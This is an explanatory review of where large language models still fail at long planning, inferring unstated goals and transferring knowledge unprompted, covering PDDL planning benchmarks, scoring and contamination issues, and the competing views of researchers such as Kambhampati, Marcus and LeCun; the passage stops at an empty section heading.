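# Long planning, unstated goals and unprompted transfer: where large language models still fail

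## Planning, goal inference and transfer, and how each is tested

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, such as answers, translations, summaries or code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2022 researchers have reported three related failures in these models. They lose track of long plans, miss goals and conditions that people leave unstated, and do not apply learned knowledge in a new setting unless told to. Some of these failures have shrunk sharply since 2024, and others persist in models of 2026. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary, because the same wrong answer can have different causes, and because a careless scoring method can miss a failure or record one that did not happen.

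### The model and the software around it

A language model receives a prompt, which is text from a user or a program, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains why this design has difficulty with long problems. Language models are generally feedforward networks, which means that information runs through the network once, in one direction, for each token. A single pass generally cannot follow a long chain of reasoning, but if the model writes out its intermediate steps, later passes can read them. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, without being asked for one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, credit the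 extra computing power spent on these steps with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

A tool is a separate program that the model can call, such as a calculator. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions (many papers call it a "scaffold"). *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a fixed model and a harness that calls it repeatedly, keeps a record between calls and uses earlier answers to choose later queries. A published score therefore often reflects both the model and the harness. Training can also replace some of what the harness does. In the same paper's experiments on modular arithmetic, a model trained with longer chains of thought matched and eventually beat a shorter-chain model whose harness ran a search for it.

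### A delivery as a planning task

A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions, and solving it means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) uses a small delivery as its example. In a slightly expanded version, a truck and a package start in Paris, a road connects Paris to London, and the goal is to have the package in London. The allowed actions are loading a package, driving to a connected city and unloading a package. A valid plan has three steps, using each action once in that order.

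| Step | What must hold before it | What holds after it |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package in Paris | Truck and package are both in Paris | Package is in the truck, truck is in Paris |
| Drive from Paris to London | Truck is in Paris, a road joins the cities | Package is in the truck, truck is in London |
| Unload the package in London | Package is in the truck, truck is in London | Package is in London |

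Driving before loading spoils the plan. The truck arrives empty, the package is still in Paris, and the unloading step has nothing to unload.

The formal definition, which Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, take as their starting point, makes this exact. Let a state *s* be the set of facts that are true at some moment. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a set of facts that it makes false, del(*a*). The action is possible in *s* only if every fact in pre(*a*) belongs to *s*, and it produces the new state

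*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, is the standard notation for writing all this down. A domain file lists the kinds of object, the relations they can stand in and the actions; a task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. The drive action might look like this, with a question mark in front of each variable:

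```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

In PDDL, an action's effects must list every change the action makes. A person who reads that the truck drove to London knows it has left Paris, but a program needs the last line to delete the old location. Anything the effects don't mention stays the same, so a package left behind in Paris is still there when the truck arrives in London.

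Because the description is complete, a search program can solve the task without using the meaning of words like "truck". Researchers use such programs, called classical planners, as a baseline for language models, and the best recent models rival them on some benchmarks. Researchers can also compare the two on obfuscated tasks, in which they replace "truck", "drive", "Paris" and every other meaningful name with a random string and leave the structure unchanged. A classical planner performs exactly as before, but a language model loses whatever help it drew from the words, and the drop in its score measures that help.

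Finding a plan and carrying out a given plan are different tasks, and Valmeekam and colleagues built separate tests for them. A model that is given the three steps above and asked where the package is after step two needs only state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of how things stand after each action. Finding a plan requires state tracking and also a choice among possible actions at every step. With four possible actions at each step, there are more than a million different sequences of ten steps, and perhaps only a handful reach the goal. We therefore can't tell from a wrong plan alone whether the model chose badly or lost track of where things were.

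### What a request leaves unsaid

Planning tasks come with a written goal, but most everyday requests are underspecified, meaning that they leave out conditions or aims the speaker expects the listener to supply. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) give the example of a phone user who asks an AI assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment.

The user's stated request is to silence her phone, and her goal is presumably to get through the appointment without interruption. She also has a motive for that goal. Perhaps she expects a diagnosis and wants to take it in, or thinks it rude to take calls in front of a doctor. There may also be a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that the answer must meet to serve her goal. For example, she could need calls from her emergency contacts to get through, in which case an assistant that silences every call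 would do what she asked but not what she needed.

An assistant can often serve a person's goal without knowing the motive behind it, so it is useful to distinguish the two. The motive matters when the request as worded is a poor way to get what the person wants. For example, if someone asks an assistant to silence her phone because she wants to escape one persistent caller, blocking that number would suit her better.

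Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from words, actions or circumstances. It overlaps with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. But many hidden constraints require no theory of mind. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cheap copy shop that cannot certify documents. To avoid sending someone there for certification, a model has to know this fact and apply it. A model could be good at inferring what people believe and still give bad advice of this sort, or the reverse, which is a reason to test the two separately.

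### Knowing something and using it

Language models, like people, can know something and still fail to use it when it would help. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense brainteasers, includes questions with an unstated physical constraint. Its analysis concludes that the errors occur because the models have the relevant facts but fail to use them in context.

Unprompted transfer is the use of knowledge gained in one setting to solve a problem in another, without a hint that it applies. Suppose a model has worked through a series of delivery tasks and found that a truck saves trips by collecting every package on its route before unloading any. It then gets a problem about hospital porters who carry samples between wards. The model can describe the truck method when asked about trucks, and it applies the method correctly to the porters when told to. But if it is given only the porters' problem,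 it sends them back and forth with one sample at a time, so it has failed to transfer the method unprompted.

A test of transfer needs all three of those measurements, because a wrong answer about porters does not by itself show why the model failed. If the model cannot state the method, it lacks that knowledge. If it can state the method but fails even with the hint, it cannot adapt the method to porters. The failure is one of *unprompted* transfer only if the model succeeds with the hint and fails without it.

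This section covers planning, goal inference and transfer together because each requires the model to keep or recover information that the immediate text does not supply. Halfway through a plan, the prompt contains the starting state, but it doesn't contain the current state, such as a truck's position, unless the model or its harness has written it down. An underspecified request omits a condition, and a transfer problem doesn't indicate which earlier lesson applies. In each case, an experimenter can add the missing information to the prompt and see whether the model still fails. Li and colleagues did this for hidden constraints. One version of a question adds that a couch is far too heavy to carry, while a control version adds an equally long remark about its grey fabric cover, to check whether any extra clause would improve the answer.

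The similarity is limited, because a planning task contains everything needed to work out where the truck is, but the assistant can't work out from the words "Do Not Disturb" that the user is at the doctor's. It has to look at her calendar or ask.

### How researchers score the answers

Plans are easy to test. A validator, usually a program named VAL, goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and updating the state, then compares the result with the goal. It accepts any valid plan, however unusual, and rejects any plan that contains an impossible action. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task and no tools, so the scores measure the model's performance without outside help. They also counted valid plans with unnecessary steps as successes. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and a good score on these tests is little evidence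 that a model can do it.

No program can check whether advice about a couch is sensible, so researchers rely on human agreement. Li and colleagues drafted 141 scenarios, each offering two actions, and had five people judge every version of each. They kept a scenario only if at least four of the five preferred the same action and it met further conditions on their confidence and on how natural the text sounded. One hundred passed. One rejected question assumed that jewellers don't replace watch batteries, though many do. This filtering makes the answer key defensible but excludes the unclear cases, where real advice is often hardest.

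When a model acts over many steps or answers at length, researchers often have a second language model grade it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter give their judge model a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each scenario. If a user asks the assistant to delete old documents to free up space, one criterion might be that it checked for a backup first. The assistant must meet every criterion to pass. On a random sample, the judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the pass rates can be used to rank models against each other but not to estimate how often an assistant goes wrong in ordinary use.

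Judges can also make serious errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. Given only the question, the correct answer and the response, the judge made no mistakes. They then added a note describing the hidden constraint, and used the same note for versions of the questions with that constraint removed. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong.

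Those versions exist because of a weakness in plain accuracy. If every question in a test has a hidden constraint that favours the more laborious option, a model that always picks the laborious option gets full marks without noticing anything. Paired questions expose it. The experimenter writes each question twice, with and without the constraint, and changes as little as possible: in one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", and the load is no longer too heavy to carry. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be how often the model makes the choice that the constraint demands when the constraint applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> how often it makes the same choice when the constraint is gone. Selectivity is the difference,

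*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>.

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always makes the demanding choice has *p*<sub>A</sub> = *p*<sub>R</sub> = 1 and scores 0, the same as one that never detects a constraint. The human raters made the demanding choice 96.5 per cent of the time when the constraint applied and 9.8 per cent when it did not, for a selectivity of 0.867. That figure is probably a little high for people in general, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios.

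### Contamination

None of these methods helps if the test is contaminated, meaning that the model's training text included the test questions or close variants of them. The model can then reproduce a memorized answer, and outsiders can rarely search the training text to check.

Researchers usually test planning on newly generated tasks to limit the role of recall. Corrêa and colleagues made 45 in each of eight domains, such as stacking blocks or running a lift. But a familiar strategy may still solve a new task in a familiar domain, and obfuscating the task by replacing its names with random strings does not fully prevent this. In its chains of thought, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently identified an obfuscated puzzle from its structure alone, including Sokoban, a well-known game about pushing boxes. It identified four of the eight domains this way. It never identified the other four, yet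 obfuscation barely lowered its results on them, so recall may have helped it but does not explain all of its performance.

Questions that test hidden constraints can become less reliable once they are widely shared. In February 2026, a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash spread across social media, and any model trained since may have memorised the answer. Pairing each question with a version that lacks the constraint offers partial protection, because the memorised answer is wrong for that version.

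Contamination undermines tests of transfer, which are meant to check whether a model can apply knowledge learned in one context to a problem in another. If a textbook in the training data already applied the truck method to hospital porters, a correct answer is recall. The safest tests therefore use knowledge the experimenter made up.

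## Four views of what the failures mean

Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about what they mean. Some think language models fail at planning because of the kind of system they are, and that more training of the same sort won't fix this. Others think the failures reflect an early stage of training and are already diminishing. A third view is that models can now solve most fully stated problems and struggle mainly to work out what the problem is. A fourth is that the tests have exaggerated both failure and success. Several of the people below hold more than one of these views.

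### Structural failure: retrieval instead of search

The best-known structural argument comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, starts from the fact that a language model learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. The model builds a likely continuation piece by piece, mixing fragments of many texts, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. Kambhampati calls the model's process approximate retrieval and thinks it explains both why the models can be inventive and why they make things up.

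Planning, as he uses the word, requires search. A planner tries sequences of actions, works out where each one leads and drops those that break a precondition. A model trained on thousands of accounts of deliveries can write "load, drive, unload" without doing any of this, because the words usually come in that order. If the truck must first collect a key from another city, the usual order is wrong, and the only way to find that out is to check the preconditions.

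Kambhampati grants that models know a great deal about actions and standard recipes, but he denies that they can assemble this knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. He thinks people miss the difference because they often ask for plans that nobody will carry out line by line. A model's wedding plan, for example, can look fine even if two of its bookings clash.

A correct plan doesn't show whether the model found it by searching or retrieved it from memory. Kambhampati compares this to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. Their answers may once have shown how they reason, but now they mostly show whether the candidates have studied lists of interview questions. He therefore relies on obfuscated tasks, which are harder to solve by retrieval, and GPT-4's score collapsed on them.

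Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, add an argument from computing time. A model spends the same time on each token, however hard the question is. But there is no general limit on how long it can take to find out whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, so a model that answers "yes" or "no" at once can't have worked it out. An obvious objection is that a reasoning model gets more time by writing more before it answers. They respond in a footnote that prompting or training a model to work step by step changes the original problem. This was a fair point about the models of early 2024, but it is weaker now that developers train their leading models to work this way.

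Kambhampati also rejects two common remedies. Training a model on solved planning problems may improve its guesses, but he says it only turns planning into a retrieval task. Asking a model to check its own plan helps only if it checks plans better than it writes them. For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one, but Kambhampati argues that this matters for a program that works out its solutions. In his view, a model that retrieves guesses at solutions will also retrieve guesses at whether they are right. His group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. The model sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to recognise it and went on to give a wrong one.

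### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati's practical proposal is to let the language model suggest plans and have other programs, called critics, decide whether to accept them. He calls the arrangement LLM-Modulo, and it runs as a loop:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A language model converts the plan into whatever format each critic needs.
3. Hard critics check correctness. For a PDDL task this can be the validator VAL, while a travel plan might need a critic for the budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may themselves be language models.
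4. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback can be a bare refusal, one error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair.
5. The model writes another candidate, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts one or the attempts run out.

Any plan the loop outputs is correct if the critics' description of the world is correct. But the loop may never output a plan, because the model has to eventually propose a good one. With VAL as the critic and up to fifteen rounds of feedback, models solved 82 per cent of ordinary block-stacking tasks. They solved about 10 per cent on an obfuscated version, which Kambhampati and colleagues attribute to the models struggling to produce plausible candidates.

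They keep people out of the loop because someone who knows the answer and keeps telling a model to try again may unintentionally steer it to the right plan, much as people unconsciously cued Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Instead, experts help describe each domain once, and users help complete an unclear request before the loop starts.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that classical planners can use far less computation than LLM-Modulo on problems those planners can handle. LLM-Modulo is meant for problems they can't handle, such as a holiday request in ordinary English. Its weakness is that someone has to build the critics, and nobody knows how to write a sound critic to judge the quality of an essay.

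### What changed with reasoning models

Kambhampati's group had to revise its position when reasoning models appeared. Its first evaluation of OpenAI's o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), reports "a quantum improvement" on the group's own planning benchmark, though o1 was still far from a perfect score. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues accept that writing a chain of thought improves a model's answers, but deny that the text is a reliable record of how the model reached them.

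Their main evidence comes from networks they trained on mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search algorithm working through it, and the resulting path. They then trained other networks on examples that paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Accuracy stayed high, dipping only when a network's training mixed correct and swapped records. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can help without making sense, but weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, whose developers don't publish the raw chains of thought.

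In July 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that reasoning models still perform approximate retrieval, which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He didn't dispute the results, and said "We are in wondrous times" when asked about an OpenAI model's solution to a famous open problem in mathematics.

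The newer claim, that language models retrieve approximate plans, is harder to test than the old claim that they can't plan. The old claim implies low scores, while the newer one is compatible with almost any score if the training data is broad enough. The newer claim does still imply that accuracy should fall on problems unlike those in training, and that the length of a model's working should depend more on how familiar a problem is than on how hard it is. On length, Kambhampati and colleagues report that a network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long search records when the start and goal lay in open space, where a search would have finished almost at once. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on obfuscated tasks than on the originals. That fits the newer claim too, because obfuscation makes a task less familiar without making the search any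 longer, but it would also fit a model that searches and has to keep track of meaningless names.

### Structural failure: Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, bases his case on how neural networks generalise. He told Communications of the ACM about a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks returned some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a final 1. Someone who understood the rule could have applied it to odd numbers without seeing one first.

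Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness on a larger scale. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models broke down on larger versions of simple puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus points out that a short algorithm solves the puzzle at any size and that code for it is easy to find online. He concludes that a model that succeeds with four discs and fails with eight hasn't learned the algorithm.

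Marcus also addresses the objection that many people fail with eight discs too. He replies that general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory shouldn't lose its place. That unreliability is a good reason not to trust such a system with infrastructure, but it is weaker evidence that the system can't reason, since we don't draw that conclusion about people who lose track of the discs.

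In April 2026, Marcus argued in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that hybrids of neural networks and explicit rules or programs are a stronger starting point than language models alone. By November, according to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he was claiming that AI companies had all adopted this approach by surrounding their models with conventional code, and that none wanted to admit it. Infobae's example is Claude Code, a programming assistant whose source code Anthropic published by mistake in March 2026. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 per cent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop of model requests and program actions.

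The amount of code in a harness is weak evidence of where the reasoning happens. Infobae explains that the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject, whereas the expert systems of the 1980s encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules. A harness also can't explain the planning scores that Corrêa and colleagues report, because their models had no tools.

In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus names Kambhampati and Yann LeCun among those who share his doubts. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, emphasizes world models. A world model predicts how an action will change the current state, so a system that has one can compare the consequences of different actions before choosing. In a PDDL task, the experimenter writes this model out in full. Outside such tests, nobody supplies a complete list of preconditions and effects, and LeCun doubts that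 predicting text is enough to learn a world model. He has also argued that small errors multiply as an answer gets longer. For both reasons, he holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

The three sceptics don't agree on a remedy. In a 2022 interview with TechTalks, republished by The Next Web, Kambhampati said that a system that can plan would need to acquire world models. But according to the notes for a later podcast, Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*, he thinks it's a mistake to build them from video alone. His own proposal, LLM-Modulo, keeps the language model and adds critics. If it works well, the structural limit is real but engineers can work around it, which is a more hopeful conclusion than LeCun's.

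### A stage of training

Corrêa and colleagues interpret the history of planning tests very differently. GPT-3.5 solved none of their tasks, but after two more years of development, the best models matched strong classical planners. They think GPT-5 likely improved so much because it was trained on problems that require reasoning, and they say the question of whether language models can plan "is settling". They also cite results on obfuscated tasks, which had been the sceptics' best evidence. The strongest models kept most of their performance without meaningful names, so familiar words can't fully explain their success.

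This kind of training should help with planning because plans are as easy to check as code. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) explains that training is particularly powerful where an external program can check the work, as in mathematics or coding, because the check gives the model a strong and objective signal. To train a model on deliveries, for example, a developer could use a program to generate thousands of tasks with different cities, trucks and packages. The model makes eight attempts at each task, writing out its working before every plan. For one task, the validator accepts two of the eight. The developer's software then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the two successful attempts more probable and text like the others less probable.

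After many rounds, the habits that lead to valid plans should become stronger. One such habit might be noting the truck's position after each move. Nobody has to write an example solution, and the developer can make the tasks harder as the model improves.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe the procedure in much the same way, as compiling the verifier's signal into the model. They mention a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that intelligence means moving the test into the part that generates the guesses. They disagree with Corrêa and colleagues about whether the model ends up with a general method of planning or a very large stock of fragments that have worked before.

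One detail from the planning tests shows how hard it is to tell these apart. On block-stacking tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This method is well known, so the model may have retrieved it. But it also works for any number of blocks, and a person who used it would get credit for planning.

The training explanation has two gaps. Developers normally reward only the final answer, so a chain of thought with many invalid steps earns full credit if the plan happens to work. In the maze experiments, this kind of training raised accuracy without necessarily making the written steps more valid. Developers also disclose little about which problems they train on. If GPT-5's training included thousands of PDDL tasks, its scores are less impressive than if the ability carried over from mathematics and code.

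If the training explanation is right, models should improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, and more slowly on tasks where success depends on what somebody wanted.

### Finding the problem

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter argue that the next frontier is now meeting the requirements that people leave unstated, rather than "more sophisticated tool use or longer planning." They point out that most tests of AI agents fully describe what counts as success.

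In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can share a podcast, one earbud each. Connecting them takes two actions. But stereo sound sends different signals to the two ears, so each listener may miss part of the podcast unless the assistant switches to mono. The volume balance is also set heavily to one side, and switching to mono pauses the podcast. In the sample solution, a model handles all of this in eight simple steps. The hard part is realising that the goal is for both people to hear everything. Given that goal, a classical planner would find the steps instantly.

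Sirdeshmukh and Wetter have some reason to treat this as a separate ability. In their tests, newer models didn't always do better than older ones from the same company, and extra reasoning time made little difference. They suspect that the results depend more on what developers emphasise in training than on general capability. If so, the weakness may be easier to fix than it looks. A developer could train models using the simulated phone and pass-or-fail criteria that come with their scenarios. But a model trained this way might still miss kinds of unstated needs that nobody had thought to include.

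The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from company data in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the result as a success or a failure, and that real work is messier. He calculates that models inside OpenAI and Google reliably complete tasks that take minutes, whereas forecasts based on benchmarks would suggest tasks that take many hours.

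Naam's data only partly fits the argument about unstated goals. Before making the comparison, he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards in case its researchers had set ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter would want some of those ambiguous tasks in the test, since they care about the skill of coping with them. A large gap remains after the adjustment, so unclear requests probably aren't the only thing that makes real work hard.

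### Errors of measurement

Some tests make models look worse than they are. Sébastien Bubeck, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's puzzle results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article cites no new run of Apple's experiment. Still, all the researchers the magazine interviewed accepted that failures in smaller, openly available models may not carry over to the newest ones.

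Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test has this kind of bias built in. When a model solved one of their draft scenarios, another model made it harder, for example by adding timing constraints, and the cycle continued until a model failed or the attempts ran out. This is a sensible way to build a difficult test, but it means that the best model's failure on about half the scenarios partly reflects how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose them.

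Other tests overstate the models' abilities. Li and colleagues wrote their paired questions to catch one such case, a model that always picks the laborious option. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could solve carefully designed visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. Kambhampati has complained for years that planning tests leave out what he considers the difficult part when their steps can't interfere with one another.

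Researchers can also misread an accurate measurement. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, noticed that its R1 model wrote longer and longer chains of thought during training, and took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the training method itself encourages longer text, partly because it spreads the reward for a correct answer evenly over everything the model wrote.

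These criticisms give reason to discount particular results, but they don't explain away every failure. The planning tests of Corrêa and colleagues leave little room for generous or unfair marking, and obfuscation still lowered the total score of every model that had solved anything.

### Points of dispute

The four views lead to different expectations on seven points.

- Does planning survive without familiar words? If models mainly retrieve plans, random names should do lasting damage. If training has taught them a method, the damage should be small and should shrink in newer models.
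- Can a model recover from errors over a long sequence? LeCun's argument assumes that errors accumulate. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes could go on much longer than its error rate per step would suggest.
- Do test results carry over to real work? Corrêa and colleagues measured performance on tasks with nothing left out, and Naam doubts that such scores reveal much about an ordinary working day.
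- Do models respond to hidden constraints, or do they just tend towards the cautious answer?
- Do they infer goals? A model might notice that a couch is too heavy to carry and still misjudge why someone wants it moved.
- Does knowledge transfer unprompted? Marcus would expect failure far from the training data, whereas training on mathematics and code looks much more promising if the skills carry over to new subjects.
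- Do the failures share a cause? Marcus would trace most of them to poor generalisation beyond the training data. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter treat the inference of unstated needs as an ability of its own, which could stay weak while planning improves. If the tests are at fault, some of the failures have no cause in the model at all.

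## Finding a long plan when the problem is fully stated

Formal planning tasks specify the starting state, the goal and every rule, so an unclear request can't explain a wrong plan. This makes them a good way to test the structural view against the training view, and researchers now have four years of results. Early models failed almost completely, but in a 2026 comparison the best model solved slightly more tasks than the best classical planner. Models still score poorly on other recent tests, though most of these used older models or gave the model little space to write out its reasoning.

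### Blocksworld and PlanBench

Much of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, a domain in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put one down there, lift one off another block, or stack one on another. It must be empty to take a block, and it can't take a block that has another on top.

Three blocks are enough to make planning tricky. Suppose C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the hand pursues either half of the goal without regard to the other, it gets in its own way. If it puts B on C at once, it buries A under both. If it clears A and puts A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. The shortest plan has six steps: lift C off A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

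Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench, first released in 2022, largely around tasks like this one. Its main test has 600 of them, and in other parts a model must check a plan or predict the result of carrying one out. The tasks are small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps according to Corrêa and colleagues. Five blocks can be arranged into towers in only 501 ways, so a classical planner can check them all.

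The language models of 2022 solved only a few per cent of the tasks, and GPT-4 later solved about a third. PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, an obfuscated version that originally used unrelated English words rather than random strings. Picking up a block, for example, became "attack". GPT-4 solved almost none of these tasks.

In 2024, Kambhampati's group reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8 per cent of the 600 ordinary tasks. It also solved 52.8 per cent of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks, far more than any earlier model. But on 110 larger tasks, with up to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved only about 24 per cent. So o1 may have become good only at small tasks in familiar words. Researchers needed much larger tasks, with and without meaningful names, to test whether newer models had the same limits.

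### Competition-sized tasks

Corrêa and colleagues ran that test, with results up to May 2026. Their eight domains come from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The prompt for each new task contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They also ran three classical planners on the same 360 tasks, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Two of them, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks of that competition, and the third, LAMA, is a common baseline.

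The new Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks. Ten blocks can be arranged in almost 59 million ways, so trying them all becomes impractical near the low end of this range. Some of the plans LAMA found have more than 1,000 steps.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, ahead of Scorpion Maidu with 234, DecStar with 227 and LAMA with 204. GPT-5 solved 205. The table gives the number solved out of 45 in each domain, with results on obfuscated tasks in separate columns. Scorpion Maidu has only one column because the names don't affect its results.

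| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with several robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Carry lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
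| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers that collect and send data | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners, then tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All | | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better planner. Some of the variation is clearly chance. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with meaningful ones, though the random names can hardly have helped. Someone who used the best of the three planners for each domain would also have solved 253 tasks, but could only have chosen that way with hindsight. Rough equality is still remarkable for systems that were not built as planners.

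The improvement over time is much larger than any chance variation. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 appeared less than four months later and solved ten times as many, which fits the training view.

The models also produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps. The longest was a GPT-5 plan of 1,729 steps for a Miconic task. Such a plan may include unnecessary moves, but each step had to be possible at that point in the plan.

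### Where models win and where they trail

The models did best in domains with repetitive plans. In Spanner, a single routine of walking, collecting and tightening works at any size, and three models solved all 45 tasks. The planners had more trouble, probably because many of them estimate the distance to a goal using the simplifying assumption that a fact never becomes false once it is true. Each spanner works only once, but under this assumption one spanner is enough for every nut. A planner can then leave behind spanners that it will need later and can't go back for. Part of the models' lead therefore reflects a weakness of the planners in this domain.

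In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks, whereas LAMA solved 34. A rover task can involve up to 29 vehicles, each moving between sites, taking samples or pictures and sending back data, so a plan has to order many partly independent jobs. Sokoban is hard because some moves can't be undone. The player can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One wrong push early on can make the goal impossible, so a solver has to look far ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved 15 Sokoban tasks each, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

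The gap on Miconic is the most surprising, because the puzzle is easy. A plan in which the lift carries its passengers one at a time is always valid. All three planners solved all 45 tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine and GPT-5 missed ten. Some of the tasks have hundreds of passengers, so the models may have found a valid method but failed to carry it out, by skipping a passenger, losing track of the lift or reaching their output limit.

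### What random names show

A model trained on many Blocksworld solutions may associate the word "unstack" with the start of a plan and "stack" with its end. Obfuscating the action names removes these cues.

The structural view predicts a large and lasting loss, and for some models the loss was large. GPT-4.1 lost all 20 of its solved tasks, DeepSeek-R1 lost 41 per cent and GPT-5 lost 26 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 5.7 per cent, which left it three tasks behind Scorpion Maidu. But newer models don't always lose less. Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than GPT-5 and lost only 12 per cent, so how a model is trained may matter as much as its age.

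Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four domains despite the random names: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. Its total fell by seven tasks on these domains, from 104 to 97, and by seven on the four it didn't recognise, from 141 to 134. This suggests that recognition didn't produce most of the good result, because the model should otherwise have done much worse on the domains it didn't recognise.

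This is good but inconclusive evidence against simple recall. All eight domains were public before Google trained the model, and Miconic and Rovers have been standard planning tests for over twenty years. A model could use a familiar structure without naming it in its chain of thought. The results show that the best model no longer needs familiar words, but not how well it would handle a kind of problem that was new to it.

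### Component skills

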